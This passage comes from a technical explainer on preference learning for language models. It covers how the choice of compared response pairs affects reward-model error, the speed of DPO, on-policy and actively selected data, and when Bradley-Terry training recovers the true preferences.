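| One response against each of the others | 9 | 100 | 0.28 |
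| Every response against every other | 45 | 20 | 0.20 |

Shah and colleagues prove that with d items and n comparisons, the total squared error scales as d²/n if every item is compared with every other, or if one item is compared with all the rest. No layout can achieve a better rate. For the chain and the two joined groups, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as d³/n. With ten times as many items, the first two layouts need 100 times as many comparisons for the same total error, while the chain and the joined groups need at least 1,000 times as many. The chain and the joined groups also had the largest errors in simulations.

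The proofs use the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair comes up. To see what this eigenvalue measures, suppose we give every response a number so that the numbers average zero and their squares sum to one. For each pair, we square the difference between its two numbers and multiply by the pair's share of comparisons, then add up the results. The eigenvalue is the smallest possible total. It is zero for a disconnected graph, because all responses in the same part can have the same number. It is small when only a few comparisons join two large groups. The upper bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue.

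Han and colleagues give a bound for each gap that holds when the number of responses is large. One term depends on the resistance between the two responses, and another on the eigenvalue for the whole graph. When the graph is well connected and no pair is compared more than once, the resistance depends mainly on how many comparisons each of the two responses took part in. The bound also holds when a developer picks pairs at random and some are far more likely to be picked than others, as long as every pair among the m responses has a probability well above (log m)²/m.

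### A measure of connectivity

These results assume a free reward for every response. Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea to any type of reward model. They consider two reward functions f and g that the model could represent, and compare how much they differ on the training comparisons with how much they differ on the test responses:

connectivity = smallest possible value of D(f, g) / V(f, g)

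- D(f, g) is the average squared difference between the gaps under f and under g, taken over the comparison distribution.
- V(f, g) is the variance of f − g over the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

If two reward functions give the same reward gaps on all training comparisons but different gaps at test time, the connectivity is zero and we cannot tell from the data which function is right. If the connectivity is high, any two functions whose gaps differ at test time must also have noticeably different gaps on the training pairs.

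When there are m free rewards and the test draws responses uniformly, connectivity equals m times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. For A, B and C, it is 3 if each pair makes up a third of the comparisons, 1.5 if half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C, and 0 if no comparison includes C. The four layouts in the table above have connectivities of 0.11, 0.14, 1.1 and 2.2.

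For a linear layer with fixed representations, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The matrix describes how much the two representations in a training pair differ in each direction, relative to how much representations vary at test time. In the example with A and B, the training pair did not differ in length, so connectivity is zero if the test responses vary in length. Unlike the Fisher information that Shen and colleagues use, this matrix leaves out p(1 − p), so it does not depend on the rewards.

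A more flexible model can represent more functions f and g, so its connectivity cannot be higher than that of a simpler model it includes. Pukdee and colleagues suggest computing connectivity for a linear model first. If it is low, it will be at least as low for a full network that includes the linear model.

### Error and accuracy bounds

Connectivity appears in a bound on how far the learned gaps are from the true ones. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model can represent the true rewards, and that all rewards lie between −B and B. With high probability,

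average squared error of test gaps ≤ constant × T / (c × connectivity)

T grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with the number of training pairs. The number c is the lowest information any comparison can have, σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)), because no gap can exceed 2B.

The proof has three steps. First, a standard result from learning theory bounds how much the learned model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Second, the loss has curvature of at least c in the gap, so a small excess loss means a small squared error on the training comparisons. Third, dividing the bound on that error by the connectivity gives a bound on the error for the test pairs.

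The bound shows which quantities affect the error, but it is too loose to predict the error's size. The constant c is 0.105 if rewards may range from −1 to 1, but only about 0.00005 if they may range from −5 to 5. One term in the bound shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, whereas the squared error in Shah and colleagues' result for free rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the number of pairs.

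To get from errors to accuracy, Pukdee and colleagues use the fact that an estimated gap has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true gap. For any positive number k,

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − (average squared error of test gaps) / k²

If 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.05, then at most 0.05/0.25 = 20% of the pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more. The model therefore ranks at least 70% of the pairs correctly. Large true gaps help accuracy directly, and connectivity helps by reducing the error.

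### Easy and hard rejected responses

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known rewards. They used sixteen random vectors as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network to define the true rewards, which lay between −1 and 1. They varied how often low-reward and high-reward responses appeared as the rejected one, and adjusted the distribution of chosen responses to keep the true preference probabilities the same.

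Sampling rejected responses almost uniformly gave the highest estimated connectivity, about 4.0. Estimated connectivity fell to 0.03 with the strongest tilt towards low-reward responses ("easy negatives") and to 0.006 with the strongest tilt towards high-reward ones ("hard negatives"). The trained networks had poor accuracy at both extremes.

The term "easy negatives" is misleading here. Developers usually use it for pairs of a good response and an obviously bad one. In this experiment, the chosen responses must follow nearly the same distribution as the rejected ones to keep the preferences fixed, so a strong tilt means comparing a few bad responses with each other. The experiment shows the harm of comparing only a narrow set of responses, but it does not test pairing good responses with obviously bad ones.

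Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but it was not always high when connectivity was high. Connectivity describes the worst case, the pair of reward functions that is hardest to tell apart, and the true rewards may be much easier to learn. When the true gaps between rewards are tiny, even a small error can reverse the ranking.

Another experiment separated these influences by multiplying all true rewards by a constant. For each constant, Pukdee and colleagues compared uniformly sampled rejected responses with a distribution optimised for connectivity. The optimised distribution always had higher connectivity, but it improved accuracy only when the constant was large, because a small constant left the gaps between true rewards too small for better connectivity to help. They also spaced the true rewards evenly, keeping their order, so that no gap was smaller than 0.125. This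 raised accuracy considerably for small datasets, especially on pairs whose rewards had been closest.

### Connectivity of four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real data. They trained a linear layer on fixed representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP contains answers from Reddit, and UltraFeedback covers general requests to chatbots. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, and a strong reward model relabeled them.

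| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP led to higher accuracy than the two safety datasets even though its gaps are smaller. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity with the test pairs. UltraFeedback led to higher accuracy than SHP, which they attribute to UltraFeedback's larger gaps. Both explanations fit the theory, but four datasets are too few to confirm it. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a similar average gap, yet its accuracy is no higher.

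Also, the gaps in the table are learned, while the theory concerns true gaps. A true gap of 10 would mean that the better response wins 99.995% of the time, far more agreement than human labellers show. The learned gaps probably reflect how closely the linear layer fitted the training labels.

The connectivity values also need careful interpretation. This version of the measure would be 1 if training and test comparisons had exactly the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 on its own test set. This is probably because the smallest eigenvalue reflects the least-covered of several thousand directions, and a sample of 10,000 pairs covers some of them poorly by chance. SHP's value could be higher simply because the two responses in its pairs have representations that are further apart.

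Connectivity depends only on which responses labellers compare. Replacing every label in UltraFeedback with a coin toss would leave its connectivity unchanged, but a reward model could then learn nothing useful from it. The labels in the four datasets come from different sources and reflect different standards, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from how well each dataset's labels agree with the test labels.

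## How the choice of pairs sets the speed of learning

Two sets of comparisons can determine the same rewards, yet a model may need many more updates or labels to learn them from one set than from the other. Papers often recommend pairs with a strong signal, which can mean a large single update, a large average update, or a lot of information about the gap between the two responses' rewards.

### Update size and information

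The table compares the three for free rewards with η = 0.1. Here p is the true probability that the first response wins, and q is the predicted probability. The size of a single update is an average that ignores direction.

| Pair | p | q | Size of a single update | Average update | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, model predicts this | 50% | 50% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Evenly matched, model predicts a gap of 2 | 50% | 88.1% | 0.050 | −0.038 | 0.25 |
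| True gap of 2, model predicts an even match | 88.1% | 50% | 0.050 | +0.038 | 0.105 |
| True gap of 2, model predicts this | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.021 | 0 | 0.105 |

In the first row, individual updates are large and each label is as informative as possible, but the average update is zero because the model has nothing left to correct. A developer with plenty of labels but little computing time wants large average updates, while one who pays for every label wants each label to be informative.

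### Why uniform sampling leaves part of the error

Shi and colleagues use their model with free scores to study how many steps DPO needs. They assume true rewards between 0 and 1, and each step uses the exact average over all pairs and labels, as if labels were unlimited. They also assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the choice of pairs affects the speed of learning but not the final rewards.

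Let e(A, B) be the true gap between A and B minus the model's gap. Subtracting B's average update from A's gives the change in the model's gap, so

new e(A, B) = old e(A, B) − η × sum over j of [w(A, j) × (p(A, j) − q(A, j)) − w(B, j) × (p(B, j) − q(B, j))]

where j runs over all m responses and w is how often the developer samples each pair.

The right-hand side contains errors in probabilities, while e is an error in rewards. For small errors, the slope s of the sigmoid converts one into the other: p − q ≈ s × e. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.197 at a gap of 1. Suppose that w × s had the same value c for every pair. Since e(A, j) − e(B, j) equals e(A, B) for every j, the sum would be c × m × e(A, B), which gives

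new e(A, B) ≈ (1 − η × c × m) × old e(A, B)

A step size of η = 1/(c × m) would remove the whole error in one step, to first order. Under uniform sampling, w is the same for every pair but s varies, so in general no single step size removes the error in all gaps at once, and some error remains after each step.

Shi and colleagues prove that with their step size, no gap is off by more than 0.588^T after T steps. In the proof, the first step brings every error below 0.214. The model's gaps then never exceed 1.214, so the slope stays above 0.176 and each later step shrinks the largest error to at most 0.588 of its previous size. They also prove that, for three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, uniform sampling can shrink the error by no more than a constant factor per step near the solution, even with other step sizes up to twice theirs.

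### Sampling in inverse proportion to the slope

A developer can make w × s constant by sampling each pair in inverse proportion to the slope. At a gap of z, the inverse of the slope is e^z + e^(−z) + 2. Mixing two kinds of pairs produces these weights. Some pairs are drawn uniformly, and the others take one response from a distribution proportional to e^reward and one from a distribution proportional to e^(−reward). The linear term then cancels, and the new error is at most half the square of the largest old error.

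The true rewards are unknown, but the model's own rewards can take their place at a small cost in speed.

| Sampling | Bound after T steps | Bound after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.588^T | 0.07 |
| Inverse slope, true rewards | 0.5^(2^T − 1) | 5 in 10 billion |
| Inverse slope, model's rewards | 0.611^(2^T − 1) | 2 in 10 million |

The sampling itself changes very little. With true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the pairs A–B and A–C each rise from 33.3% to 35.9% of comparisons, and B–C falls to 28.2%. If all three rewards start at 0, the error in the gap between A and B develops as follows:

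| Step | Uniform | Inverse slope, model's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0000004 |

The first step is identical because the model still predicts an even match for every pair. After that, inverse-slope sampling works like Newton's method, which solves an equation by dividing the remaining error by the current slope. (Because B and C are tied, a better step size would also speed up uniform sampling here. With three different rewards, it could not cancel every error.)

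The slope equals p(1 − p), which is also the information one comparison gives about the gap. Inverse-slope sampling therefore favours lopsided pairs, whose labels are the least informative. This does no harm when labels are unlimited, but real projects usually run short of labels before steps. In the example, uniform sampling brings the error under 0.01 in three steps, but estimating the gap between A and B to a standard error of 0.01 takes about 51,000 labelled comparisons of the two.

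### Noisy gradients and real language models

With noisy gradients, the guarantee is weaker. Shi and colleagues prove that if the noise scale is below 1/576, inverse-slope sampling reduces the typical error to at most 14 times that scale. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of one over the noise scale, so the error is no longer guaranteed to square at every step. The version that relies on the model's own rewards must also discard some pairs with predicted gaps above 1. Shi and colleagues do not establish how fast uniform sampling learns under noise, so their theory does not show that inverse-slope sampling has an advantage in that case, although it did better in their simulations.

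Nobody can sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version starts from the current language model. Some pairs contain two ordinary samples from it. In the others, one response comes from a version of the model pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it. Both versions come from combining the token scores of the current and reference models.

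Shi and colleagues tested this on prompts from Safe-RLHF (a safety dataset) and Iterative-Prompt (a collection for repeated rounds of DPO). The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after three rounds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3 ± 0.5% | 79.0 ± 0.9% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3 ± 0.2% | 83.5 ± 0.9% |
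| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2% | 82.1 ± 1.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixture | 80.7 ± 0.8% | 84.4 ± 1.7% |

The mixture beats ordinary DPO by 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF, but sampling from the current model alone accounts for 5 of those points. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixture leads that simpler method by 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between seeds. Shi and colleagues scored the results with the same reward model that labelled the pairs, and they ran no public benchmarks.

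### PILAF

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule from a different goal, which is to make each DPO update point in the direction that most increases the RLHF objective under the true rewards. The gradient of that objective weights each pair of responses by e, the error in their gap, while DPO's gradient weights it by p − q, which is roughly slope × e. Sampling pairs in inverse proportion to the slope turns DPO's gradient into that of the RLHF objective, up to a second-order error.

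In half of all cases, PILAF samples both responses from the current model. In the other half, it samples one response from each of two altered models, whose token scores are

(1 + β) × current scores − β × reference scores

(1 − β) × current scores + β × reference scores

The first favours responses with a high implicit reward, and the second favours those with a low one. If the current model is still the reference model, all these scores are equal and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. The theoretical version also adjusts the half-and-half split and the weight of each prompt, but the practical version does not.

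Another theorem describes the effect of label noise when pairs are sampled with PILAF. The estimated parameters are most precise in the directions that affect the objective most, and the shortfall from the best possible objective shrinks in proportion to one over the number of labels. The theorem gives a bound only for PILAF, so other sampling rules may do equally well.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, using a reward model instead of human labellers. In iterative DPO, they collected labels for a whole new dataset before each round, while in online DPO they collected new labels at every step. The table shows the final value of the objective (higher is better).

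| Source of the pairs | Iterative DPO, second round | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current model | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest implicit reward among eight samples | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current and one from the reference model, modified loss | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In iterative DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. In online DPO, it ended with nearly the same reward as ordinary sampling (−4.88 against −4.96), and its main advantage was staying closer to the reference model. PILAF needs no extra labels per pair, but generating each pair takes about 50% more computation. As in Shi and colleagues' tests, the reward model that provided the labels also scored the results.

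### The range and quality of the sampled responses

Neither rule helps with good responses that never come up for comparison. Kim, Bai and colleagues describe how different language models can then minimise the DPO loss equally well. Given one such model, one can multiply the probabilities of all sampled responses by a common factor and distribute the remaining probability over the unsampled ones in any way without changing the loss. Suppose labellers compare only A and B, β is 1 and the reference model writes A, B and C equally often. A model that writes A 40% of the time, B 14.7% and C 45.3% has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that writes A 4%, B 1.5% and C 94.5%. The RLHF objective would distinguish the two because it averages over everything the model writes.

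Kim, Bai and colleagues study how quality affects the speed of learning in a case simple enough to solve. Each response is a number that the model draws from a normal distribution, and its reward is minus the squared distance from a target. They compare pairs of two ordinary samples with pairs made of one ordinary sample and the best of K. When the average response is three standard deviations from the target and K is large, the best-of-K pairs contain five times as much information about the model's parameters as ordinary pairs. When the average response is near the target, they contain at least a quarter less, because the best response is then close to the average one and the two responses differ less. The calculation treats every comparison as an even match, as the model predicts at the start of each round, so it leaves out the information lost when one response is almost certain to win.

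The benefit was modest in a real language model with 8 billion parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, as judged by a reward model. The model trained with DPO on the improved data beat the one trained with DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. After another round with fresh samples, its win rate rose to 58.6%, but it had also had more training.

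In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good chosen response matters more than a large difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Using UltraFeedback and a reward model's scores to measure quality, they varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant. Better chosen responses raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the chosen responses the same and widening the difference with other rejected responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

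Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current model. When β is small, every error weight is close to 0.5. The downward pushes on the rejected responses then cancel on average, because the expected gradient of the log-probability is zero for the model's own samples. Training is therefore close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results on UltraFeedback, with win rates of 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning.

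### Fixed data or the model's own responses

A developer can label one fixed dataset, or train in rounds and label new responses from the current model in each round, which are called on-policy data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy data can reduce the number of labels needed.

The coverage number C compares how much representations vary among the ideal model's responses with how much they vary among the responses of the model that supplies the data. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second in any direction. When C is large, the data contain little information about differences that matter for the ideal model, much as when connectivity is low. In the worst case, a method that uses only pairs from the initial model needs a number of labels proportional to C/ε² to reduce its parameter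 error to ε.

On-policy DPO also needs about C labels in its first round. But the updated model is closer to the ideal one, so its responses cover the important differences better and the next batch is more informative. The error then shrinks by a constant factor each round until label noise limits it. Let R be the largest possible initial error in the parameters. Each batch must contain roughly C or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger, and the number of rounds grows with log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about four rounds of 5,000 labels, or 20,000 in total, compared with 100,000 for fixed data. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they only illustrate how the requirements grow.

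The proof assumes fixed representations, bounded rewards, preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and full minimisation of the loss in every round. If the batches are smaller than the threshold, nothing guarantees that the first update improves coverage.

In the second method by Kim, Yun and colleagues, half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a set of responses selected in advance to vary evenly in all directions. This method reaches the desired precision in two rounds, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends on C. However, selecting the set requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

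On-policy data do not help every model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three language models for two rounds. They compared each model's own responses with responses in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote, and labelled both with the same preference model. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points. Each model had trained on UltraFeedback before the second round shown here.

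| Model | First round, UltraFeedback | First round, own responses | Second round, UltraFeedback | Second round, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama, which had already gone through extensive instruction training, learned three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses. Zephyr first learned more from other models' responses, then much more from its own. Sun, Li and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses and later good ones. This agrees with the theory of coverage, since a weak model rarely writes anything close to the ideal response. But they assign models to these stages partly by which data worked better, so the table alone cannot confirm the explanation.

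Pan and colleagues found that making just 10 or 20% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to about 39% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to about 27.5% when they were poor.

### Active selection of pairs

In active selection, an algorithm generates more responses than a developer can afford to label and decides which pairs to send to the labeller. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. A reward model with several output networks predicted the rewards, and disagreement between the networks measured its uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses for an AI judge, and the reward model was retrained on the growing dataset.

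The most successful rules selected pairs of responses likely to differ greatly in quality. One of them draws two random sets of plausible rewards, then pairs the response with the highest reward in one set with the response with the lowest reward in the other. On average over four collections of prompts, these rules led to better reward models and better DPO-trained models than random pairs did. They also beat a rule that selects the pairs with the most uncertain outcome. In some cases, they needed only a sixth of the labelled data to match or exceed fixed selection methods.

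Seeking uncertainty did worse even though evenly matched pairs contain the most information about the gap between their two responses. One reason is that a developer doesn't need to know every gap equally well. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that searching for the largest difference tends to find an excellent chosen response.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests an algorithm for choosing pairs in online DPO. The algorithm picks the prompts on which the current model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Across several models and judges, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

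Active selection did stabilise one fragile model. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. Stronger models showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

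The algorithms in the two studies chose from very different sets of responses. Responses from 30 models vary widely in quality, so a good selection rule can do much better than random selection, whereas samples from a single model tend to be alike. Oh and colleagues also relied on the implicit reward of the model being trained, which may be inaccurate for responses the model has not yet learned to rank.

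Selection can also happen after labelling. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the pairs with a small implicit reward gap, whereas the successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour large gaps. It reports better results than selecting pairs with large margins, both for reward models and for DPO. The two findings are compatible because a small gap on a labelled pair means that the model has not yet learned that label, which gives the pair a large error weight. A wrong label can produce the same small gap, so this kind of selection depends more on accurate labels.

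## When training recovers the preferences that produced the data

Well-chosen pairs help a reward model learn faster. Whether it ends up with the right preference probabilities is a separate question. It does if six premises hold:

| Premise | Its role in the argument |
|---|---|
| Labels come from a fixed preference distribution | Every pair has one true probability for the model to learn |
| Some reward function reproduces this distribution through the Bradley-Terry formula | One set of rewards can be right about all pairs at once |
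| The network can represent that reward function | The network can reach the lowest possible loss |
| The sampled pairs cover and connect the responses | What holds for sampled pairs extends to pairs that nobody compared |
| Data are plentiful | The average loss over the dataset is close to the expected loss |
| The optimiser reaches the minimum | Training finds the rewards that the other premises promise |

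Under these premises, the predicted preference probabilities match the true ones on every pair that labellers compare. The premise about coverage matters only for pairs they don't compare.

Labellers can disagree and still produce a fixed preference distribution. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the published version of Sun, Shen and Ton's earlier paper, derives the Bradley-Terry model from this disagreement. Every response has a true reward, each labeller adds a personal bias to it, and the labeller prefers the response with the higher total. The label is random only because the labeller is drawn at random from a population. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with the right spread, the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is exactly the sigmoid of the difference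 in their true rewards. Normally distributed biases lead to a similar model based on the normal curve.

### The loss measures the distance from the true preferences

The central step of the argument concerns one pair, A and B. Let p be the true probability that A wins and q the model's prediction. The label "A over B" costs −log q and the label "B over A" costs −log(1 − q), so the expected loss is

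−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) splits this into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label is. It doesn't depend on the model. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for an event with two outcomes, and it measures how far the predicted probability q is from the true probability p.

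The divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at z = 1:

−KL(p, q) = p log(q/p) + (1 − p) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0

The divergence is therefore zero if q = p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all prompts and pairs gives the result that Pukdee and colleagues prove:

expected training loss = constant + average of KL(p, q) over the comparison distribution

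If the Bradley-Terry premise holds and the network can represent the true rewards, some setting of its parameters makes every divergence zero. The minimum average divergence is therefore zero. Because divergences are never negative, their average is zero only if every divergence with a positive weight is zero, so q equals p on every sampled pair at the minimum.

In the running example, with each pair compared equally often, the constant is 0.619. A model that gives all three responses the same reward has an expected loss of 0.693, and one that sets A's reward higher than the others by 2 has a loss of 0.674. Even the true rewards cannot bring the expected loss below 0.619, because the labels are noisy.

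Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of more data in their synthetic setting, where the premises about the reward function hold by construction. With 128 labelled pairs, the predicted probabilities were off by 6.9 percentage points on average. The error fell to 4.3 points with 8,192 pairs and 2.8 with 131,072. The largest dataset compares each pair of responses to the same prompt roughly 64 times. With that many comparisons, label noise alone would cause an error of nearly 2 points in a table with a separately fitted reward for each response to each prompt, so noise probably accounts for much of the remaining error.

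### A test for the Bradley-Terry premise

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry premise is sure to hold. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the chosen response comes from a distribution P₊ and the rejected one comes independently from a distribution P₋. The record "A chosen, B rejected" then has probability P₊(A) × P₋(B), and the reverse has probability P₊(B) × P₋(A). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that A beats B:

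p / (1 − p) = [P₊(A) / P₋(A)] / [P₊(B) / P₋(B)]

In the Bradley-Terry model, these odds are e^(r(A) − r(B)). The two expressions agree for every pair if

r(y) = log( P₊(y) / P₋(y) )

The learned reward is therefore a log density ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. The ratio is how often a response is the chosen one divided by how often it is the rejected one.

For instance, suppose the rejected response is A, B or C with equal probability, and the chosen response is A 57.6% of the time and B and C 21.2% of the time each. The rewards are then 0.547 for A and −0.453 for both B and C, which gives the correct gaps of 1 between A and each of the others and 0 between B and C. These are also the implicit rewards of the ideal language model at β = 1, because they are log ratios of the same probabilities.

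A developer can enforce independence by taking every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The learned reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response. Suppose the strong model opens 50% of its responses with a greeting, the weak model opens 5% of its responses with one, and their responses are otherwise alike. A response with a greeting then gets a reward 2.9 higher than the same response without one, whether or not readers like greetings.

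Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is sufficient for training to recover the preferences, but not necessary. When a labeller picks between two sampled responses, the chosen and rejected responses are usually dependent, even if the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the running example, A makes up 48.7% of chosen responses and 17.9% of rejected ones, while B makes up 25.6% and 41.0%. The log-ratio formula would give a gap of 1.47 between A and B, but minimising the loss still gives the correct gap of 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that for any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, one can construct a dataset with the same preference probabilities in which the chosen and rejected responses are independent.

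When someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two texts are strongly dependent. Pukdee and colleagues regard this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

Suppose A is a short answer, B is a detailed one, and C is detailed with many caveats. Editors start from each equally often, and the edited version counts as preferred. In 80% of cases they expand A into B, add caveats to B to get C, or cut C back to A. In the other 20% they turn A into C, C into B, or B into A. B therefore beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 80% of the time. No rewards can reproduce these preferences, because B would need a higher reward than A, C a higher reward than B, and A a higher reward than C.

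A, B and C each make up a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones. The poor fit comes entirely from how these responses are paired. If a developer paired chosen and rejected responses independently at those rates, every preference probability would be 50%, and three equal rewards would fit perfectly.

Editing doesn't always have this effect. If every edit removes a mistake, responses with fewer mistakes can have higher rewards. When labellers have compared three responses in all combinations, the Bradley-Terry model can be checked directly, because it requires the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to multiply to 1. In the editing example, they multiply to 1/64. Most responses in ordinary preference data appear in only one pair, so few sets of three can be checked this way. Statistical tests of independence exist, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that they may be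 difficult to apply to data with as many dimensions as text.

### Gradient descent with one reward per response

When each response has its own reward, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The slope of the loss is minus the error weight, which shrinks as the gap grows, so the slope increases with the gap and the loss is a convex function of it. Each gap is a difference between two rewards, and an average of convex functions is convex, so the whole training loss is convex in the rewards. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum.

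The same argument covers a linear layer on fixed representations and DPO with one free score per response.

Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, analyse how fast gradient descent reaches the minimum. A finite minimum exists only if the items cannot be split into two groups such that no item in one group ever beat an item in the other. If it exists, the number of steps needed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum grows at most in proportion to

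(d / a) × log(1/ε)

Here d is the largest number of comparisons that any item took part in, and a is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian computed from the comparison counts. For ten responses, d/a is 20.4 if labellers compare them in a chain and 0.9 if they compare every pair equally often. Poor connectivity therefore slows the computation and also requires more labels.

These results assume that every step uses the whole dataset. If each step instead uses one fresh label and the step size η stays constant, the rewards keep fluctuating. For a single pair near its true gap, each label adds noise with variance 4η² × p(1 − p) to the gap, while the average update shrinks any error by a fraction of about 2η × p(1 − p). The two effects balance when the variance of the gap is about η.

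At η = 0.1, the standard deviation is therefore 0.32. With a true gap of 1, the model's gap typically varies between 0.7 and 1.3, and its predicted win rate for A varies between 66% and 79%. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers the standard deviation to 0.1, but the model then takes about ten times as many steps to correct an error.

*An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* proves a similar result for many players, with ratings capped at a maximum size. The variance of the ratings is at most proportional to the step size and is larger when the players are poorly connected. The proof compares two copies of the system that start from different ratings and receive the same match outcomes. The distance between them shrinks on average, so the starting ratings lose their influence. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) shows that, if the step size is small enough,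 no single match can push two such copies further apart.

Averaging the ratings over time removes most of the fluctuation but leaves a slight bias. Without the cap, each player's predicted win rate is correct on average, but because the sigmoid is curved, the average gap is slightly wrong, at about 1.02 instead of 1 in the example with η = 0.1. A smaller step size reduces this bias too.

### Neural networks

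In a neural network, the gap isn't a linear function of the parameters, so the loss is generally not convex. The available theorems therefore assume that training ends near a minimum, and give a number of comparisons that is enough in that case.

Sun, Shen and Ton make the following assumptions:

- A fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1.
- The true reward is a smooth function of these numbers. The parameter ν measures smoothness, and ν = 2 roughly means that the function has slopes that don't change abruptly.
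- Near-certain outcomes are rare. The share of comparisons in which one response has a chance of less than t of winning is at most proportional to t^α, for some α between 0 and 1. If rewards are bounded, α can be 1.
- The network consists of ordinary layers with bounded weights, most of them zero, and its size grows with the number of comparisons n.
- Training reaches a loss close to the lowest that such a network can achieve on the data.

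They then prove that the average divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities is at most

constant × depth of the network × (log n)² × n^(−(1 + α)ν / ((1 + α)ν + d))

This divergence caps the log ratio, so a single very bad prediction cannot make it infinite. The bound approaches zero as n grows, even though each response may appear in only one comparison. Because the same network scores both responses, the rate depends on d rather than 2d.

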